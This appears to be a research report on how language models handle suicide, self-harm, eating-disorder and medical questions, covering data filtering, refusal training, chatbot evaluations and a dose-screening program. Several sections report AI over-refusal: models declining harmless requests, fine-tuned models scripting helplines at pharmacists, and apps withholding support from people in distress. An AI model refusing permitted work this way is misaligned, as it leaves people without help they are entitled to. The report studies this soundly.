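The example refusals were conversations based on the most harmful documents, and the moral education consisted of articles explaining why such requests are wrong. The tags marked unsafe passages during training, so the system could later avoid continuations likely to lead to a tag when the finished model wrote a reply.

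According to the team, the model trained on only the safest documents did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so did not know how to respond to it. That is plausible, but selecting only those documents also changed the mix of subjects and styles. The warning tags brought the largest single improvement, but adding text that explained harm or demonstrated a refusal had already more than halved the success rate, from 43.8% to 20.0%. A developer could therefore teach a model about self-harm with text written for that purpose, without keeping every original harmful document.

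### Tendencies and precise facts

Filtering out harmful text would be a mistake if models need it to become safe. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this need applies to tendencies but not to precise facts. They use this distinction to explain why filtering worked against weapons-related biology, where a model can try to help with a weapon and still get the science wrong.

They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. This fits their explanation, since the filter targeted harmful text in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shaped a model's tendencies by adding synthetic documents to pretraining, which only marginally affected general ability. A developer could combine this with removing a narrow set of facts.

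A model's harmful responses about self-harm can stem from its tendencies or its knowledge. Encouraging self-harm is a tendency, so removing knowledge of methods would not prevent it. Stating a toxicity threshold or describing a procedure requires knowledge, which a sufficiently thorough filter on the training data could remove unless the model could infer it.

To recognise danger, a model has to learn how people express distress, and a filter aimed only at methods could keep most of the text that teaches this. The model also needs some facts about what is dangerous. If someone mentions having swallowed a household product, it should know that this may be an emergency.

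A model often needs only general facts to recognise risk. It can tell someone to get urgent help without knowing how much of a product causes harm. A developer could try to remove amounts and procedures while keeping general warnings, but this would fail for methods that involve hardly any procedure, because the warning itself would reveal most of the method. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model without these details recognises risk as well as one that has them.

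Recognizing what a person has disclosed is also not enough to produce a good reply. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts from people disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, sometimes with a label describing what the post expressed. Another model checked the replies for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. On posts from a peer-support forum, the labels significantly increased the share of replies with at least one fault for four models and significantly reduced it for none. Llama 3.1 8B refused less often with the labels, but its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

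A protocol developed with clinicians worked much better. It covered how to acknowledge distress, check immediate safety and help the person find support. It significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the label and the protocol, between 1.9% and 3.3% of the models' replies to the forum posts were faulty. The same team developed the protocol and adapted the scoring rubric, so the scoring may have favoured replies that followed the protocol, and the experiment did not measure whether the replies helped anyone. The results still suggest that developers need to teach a model how to respond, and that more knowledge of harm can't replace this.

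### Refusing too much

Refusal training also makes models decline harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Lu and colleagues explain this by how training on one request affects another:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful request in the training data, x′ is any other request, and K measures how strongly learning from one affects the model's response to the other. K is high for requests that merely sound alike, such as a threat to kill someone and a programmer's question about killing a computer process. Models trained with the standard recipe refused more than 20% of such harmless requests. For part of the training, the smallest model's probability of refusing ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms, rose to about 10%.

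The same effect can occur when people ask for help. Using no examples about self-harm, Goel and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In two models, this pattern also predicted which people in distress the model would turn away. Suppressing it almost eliminated explicit refusals, but that wasn't enough to make the replies good. The share of replies with faults rose in five of six comparisons, and fewer replies mentioned the risk of suicide.

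Lu and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by lowering K before refusal training. They gave each model 250 harmless requests that sound harmful and 500 harmful ones, and trained it to represent the two groups differently in its middle layers. They then applied standard refusal training. The table compares this two-stage method with standard refusal training alone. The second column averages four test sets and excludes a fifth, whose prompts were used in training.

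| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 88% | 72% → 81% | 59% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 88% | 95% → 94% | 71% → 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% → 92% | 93% → 91% | 61% → 59% |

The method roughly halved over-refusal with little loss of safety. General knowledge fell by one or two points on MMLU, but Llama's score on science questions dropped from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing specific to protect stored facts, and they did not test medicine separately. They identified refusals by looking for words typical of refusals, so an incorrect medical answer would have counted as a success.

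The two-stage method works because the harmful and harmless requests differ in meaning. But a nurse and a person in crisis can send the same sentence, and no training can make a model represent identical text in two ways. In that case, the model has to rely on the surrounding conversation or give an answer that is safe for both.

Another option is to make refusals more useful. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed replies that decline supportively, offer a small calming or practical step, refer the person to outside help and close with encouragement. They matched 14 handwritten replies to 8,019 prompts, including 2,578 about suicide and self-harm, and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on most of the resulting pairs. They also tried describing the approach in the original model's instructions.

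The instructions raised the share of replies that referred people to outside help from 65% to 95%, and another model's rating of the replies' relevance from 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5. They also raised refusals of harmless requests on a separate test from 13% to 24%. Fine-tuning increased referrals to almost 100% but lowered relevance to 3.4 and the model's MMLU score from 84% to 80%. Barmina and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as crises and gave the same general script regardless of the person's situation. A pharmacist with a routine question about overdose could get a helpline number instead of an answer. More varied training examples might prevent this, especially if they included clinical questions with direct answers.

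## How deployed systems answer self-harm and medical questions

Deployed chatbots combine refusal training with other safeguards, such as standing instructions from the company and software that screens messages. Outside researchers usually can't examine these parts separately, so they ask the finished product questions and record its replies.

### Thirty questions rated for risk

For a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues wrote 30 questions related to suicide. Three psychiatrists and ten psychologists rated each question from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk), based on how likely someone was to use the answer to enable suicide. The team tested three chatbots in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* (2025). The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude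 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026). The team asked each model every question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies, and counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question.

None of the models directly answered questions that clinicians rated very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the ratings made little difference. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones. ChatGPT often avoided a low-risk question about where to find support. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, and it declined even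 a very-low-risk question about national statistics.

The ratings came from a small convenience sample. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* also notes that a model might refuse because of a single word, without judging the risk.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same questions to three later OpenAI models. GPT-5 answered 34% of the high-risk questions directly, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%, so newer versions were not steadily more cautious. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered the very-high-risk questions. GPT-5.1 answered them 14% of the time, and nearly all of those answers were to the same question.

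They also tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the team. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, and it answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions. The team presents Ash's low rate of direct answers as a sign of safety, but a chatbot that answered nothing would look safest on this measure and would be useless to a student or a worried relative.

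### The same model in an app and through an API

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. The team, which included McBain, reused the 30 questions. In March 2026 they tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model every question 100 times in its company's own web app and 100 times through an application programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build the model into their products. The API tests had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds before a user's message.

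GPT-4o mini sorted the 30,000 replies into direct and indirect, and agreed with human raters on 289 of a sample of 300. These are the shares of direct replies for all five models together:

| Clinicians' rating | Questions | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Low | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 10 | 87% | 71% |
| High | 5 | 80% | 48% |
| Very high | 6 | 25% | 5% |

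The apps withheld much more at the higher risk levels while still answering nearly all the low-risk questions. Through the API, the models' rates of direct replies to very-high-risk questions ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Almost all of these replies were to three of the six questions, so the average could have been much higher or lower with different questions.

In October 2024, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also accessed through cloud services for developers, gave no direct answers at this level. The three companies' newer models answered directly 21% of the time through the API. This doesn't prove that the newer models' replies were more dangerous, because Cantor and colleagues did not grade how harmful each reply was. About two thirds of the direct replies to high-risk and very-high-risk questions also referred the person to help.

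An app's extra safeguards can also interfere with support. The clinicians gave a medium rating to two questions asking for advice about suicidal thoughts, for which a direct reply is usually right. Grok replied directly every time through the API and never in its app, though some of the app's indirect replies may still have named a crisis service. Gemini was the only model that answered slightly more often in its app (77%) than through the API (71%).

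### What a reply reveals about knowledge

One model in this study answered a very-high-risk question directly in all 100 API requests but in none of the 100 app conversations. This suggests that the model could answer and that something in the app stopped it. Someone who tested only the app might have concluded that the model lacked the information.

Repeating a question through a single interface can expose the same problem. Another model replied directly to a different very-high-risk question in 64 of 100 identical API requests. Its weights were the same each time, so its stored knowledge can't have differed between requests. Random variation in text generation determined whether it replied directly.

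A model that never refuses in testing may still lack the knowledge. The classifier checked whether a reply was specific, not whether it was true, so it would have counted an invented answer as direct. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which gave fluent but false medical explanations, could have scored as highly direct. Some of the apps' replies also mentioned search results, so a correct answer may have come from the web.

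These studies therefore measure what users are likely to receive, which matters most for users' safety. They can't show whether filtering or unlearning has removed knowledge of self-harm methods. That would take a relearning test with the model's other safeguards switched off, and when the weights are private, usually only the developer can run one.

### Whole conversations

Most studies of chatbots and suicide use a single question and reply, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research. A person in crisis may say very little at first, so what the chatbot asks next can matter more than whether it answers the first message.

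In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 chatbot conversations on five aspects of handling suicide risk. Of the 1,350 ratings, 31% indicated best practice and 24% indicated high potential for harm. The chatbots seldom missed the risk altogether (4 of the 270 ratings on detection). They much more often failed to ask whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe (144 of the 270 ratings on confirming risk).

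Another experiment by McBain's team tested how well models judge replies to someone who is suicidal. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, reports that all three models rated the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored better than trained mental health professionals had, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same as untrained school staff.

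Real conversations are harder to study because they are private. Stamatis and colleagues had access to 20,000 conversations with Ash. A separate classifier monitors Ash's conversations for signs of suicide risk and self-injury. The researchers used a language model to look for cases the classifier had missed, and clinicians confirmed 80. In 77 of these, Ash had already told the person about a crisis service. The other three involved self-injury without signs of suicide risk. The clinicians did not review conversations that neither system had flagged, so the classifier could have missed more.

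### Refusals about eating disorders and about ordinary medicine

Food advice that is harmless to most people can reinforce an eating disorder. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) combined statements about a person with requests for food advice to make 11,712 prompts. Some statements disclosed an eating disorder, and some prompts requested advice that would be unsafe for anyone. The team sent the prompts without a system prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are small open models from 2024.

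The models refused completely in 64.3% of replies. By contrast, *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, found hardly any refusals. It asked each of four commercial models 400 open-ended medical questions per language, or 3,600 in total, and counted a reply as a refusal if it declined and offered nothing of substance. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and no model refused a question in English.

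The two studies used different models, but the prompts explain much of the gap. About 93% of the eating-disorder prompts named a disorder:

| Questions | Models | Complete refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Food advice, disorder named | Three small open models | 69% |
| Food advice, no disorder named | The same three | 3% |
| Ordinary medical questions | Four commercial models | 0% to 0.44% |

A single refusal rate for "health questions" would therefore mean very little, because a researcher could raise or lower it by changing the mix of questions. Even among prompts about eating disorders, Llama refused 82% of those that mentioned anorexia nervosa but 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder.

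The low refusal rate in *HealMed* is encouraging for medical questions in general, but a model with a low overall rate could still refuse many questions about overdose care. Suppose 1% of medical questions concern overdoses, and a model refuses 40% of those and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate would be 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%. In a sample of 400 questions, it would refuse fewer than two on average and might well refuse none. The published refusal rates are broken down by language, not by medical subject, so they don't rule this out.

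A clinician who specializes in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper reviewed 268 of the replies about eating disorders. She rated all 60 complete refusals safe, even though they turned away people who had disclosed an illness. Of the 208 replies that gave advice, she rated only 93 (45%) safe. Some of the unsafe replies began with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then gave the advice anyway.

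Answering an everyday question could be risky after a user disclosed a disorder. When prompts named a disorder but made an ordinary request, the clinician rated 21 of Qwen's 23 replies unsafe, partly because asking permission to eat something can be a symptom of the illness, and answering can reinforce it. Gemma refused 94% of such prompts, and a developer would need clinical advice to tell which of these refusals are excessive.

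However, a refusal could pass the safety rating even if it left someone feeling rejected. The rating counted a reply as unsafe if it gave or reinforced guidance that could sustain disordered eating, and a refusal contains no guidance. The experts whom Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that simply redirecting people to an institution may not be effective, especially for those who are isolated and want validation. They thought some reflective conversation could help, provided the model could recognise dangerous disclosures.

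### What developers measure

Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations chosen to be difficult. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
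| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |

On the self-harm test, the share of failing replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7%. OpenAI cautions that its error rates don't represent normal traffic. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, outside experts also compared the new model with GPT-4o on 677 difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model.

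OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that the score comes from a grading model that checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy. A wrong, unhelpful or evasive reply could therefore still pass. A model that never learned about self-harm methods could also get the same score as one that learned to withhold them.

More recent results are mostly described in general terms. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A developer would want both improvements for self-harm questions, but the claim covers many kinds of harmful requests. The model's health results come from a separate test, HealthBench, and OpenAI corrected them after finding a configuration error.

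Anthropic evaluates suicide and self-harm separately from disordered eating. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) reports some regressions in how the models responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, along with very low rates of over-refusal. The company largely dealt with the regressions by changing the system prompt in its own app. That was quick, but businesses using the API have to write their own instructions. The card for Claude Opus 5 similarly reports that safety instructions in the app helped the model handle harmful requests better, and that some of its replies about harm reduction were too long and too detailed.

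According to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, the company runs its evaluations of suicide-related conversations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model itself. Like the API tests, this separates the model from one layer of the product. The company also notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous, so even experts may disagree about the best reply.

These scores can't be used to rank the companies, because each company writes its own test conversations and grades replies against its own policy. In the outside studies, every model at least got the same questions.

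### A screen that runs before the model

A safeguard can also be entirely separate from the model. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a prototype that helps health workers in Uganda with diagnosis. It runs offline on an ordinary laptop, using a model with 3 billion parameters. A wrong dose is the most harmful thing the system could produce, and the team did not trust written instructions to stop such a small model from giving doses, so they wrote a program that checks each message before the model receives it.

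The program refuses five kinds of request: doses for children or by body weight, doses of controlled or sedative drugs, other drug doses, prescriptions, and lethal doses. It checks the wording for whether the person is requesting something and whether the subject is hazardous. It allows messages that mention a hazardous subject without requesting anything, so a health worker can still record what a patient has already been given.

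The program handled all 21 test messages correctly, refusing 9 and passing 12, but that is too few to establish that it is reliable. At the upper limits of the 95% intervals, it could still miss about a third of the messages it should refuse and wrongly block about a quarter of those it should pass. The test also didn't measure how the program handles hints, slang or spelling mistakes.

A fixed rule gives the same result every time and keeps working if the developer replaces the model, and an inspector can read it. But it also refuses legitimate dosing questions from the health workers the system is meant to serve. Refusing may be sensible for a laptop tool with a small model, where a wrong dose stated confidently could kill a patient. A hospital system with access to a checked drug reference would lose more by refusing.

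The screen also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The team expects the model would ordinarily answer a dosing question if it received one. They distribute its weights through a public registry that requires no login, so anyone can download them and run the model without the screen.
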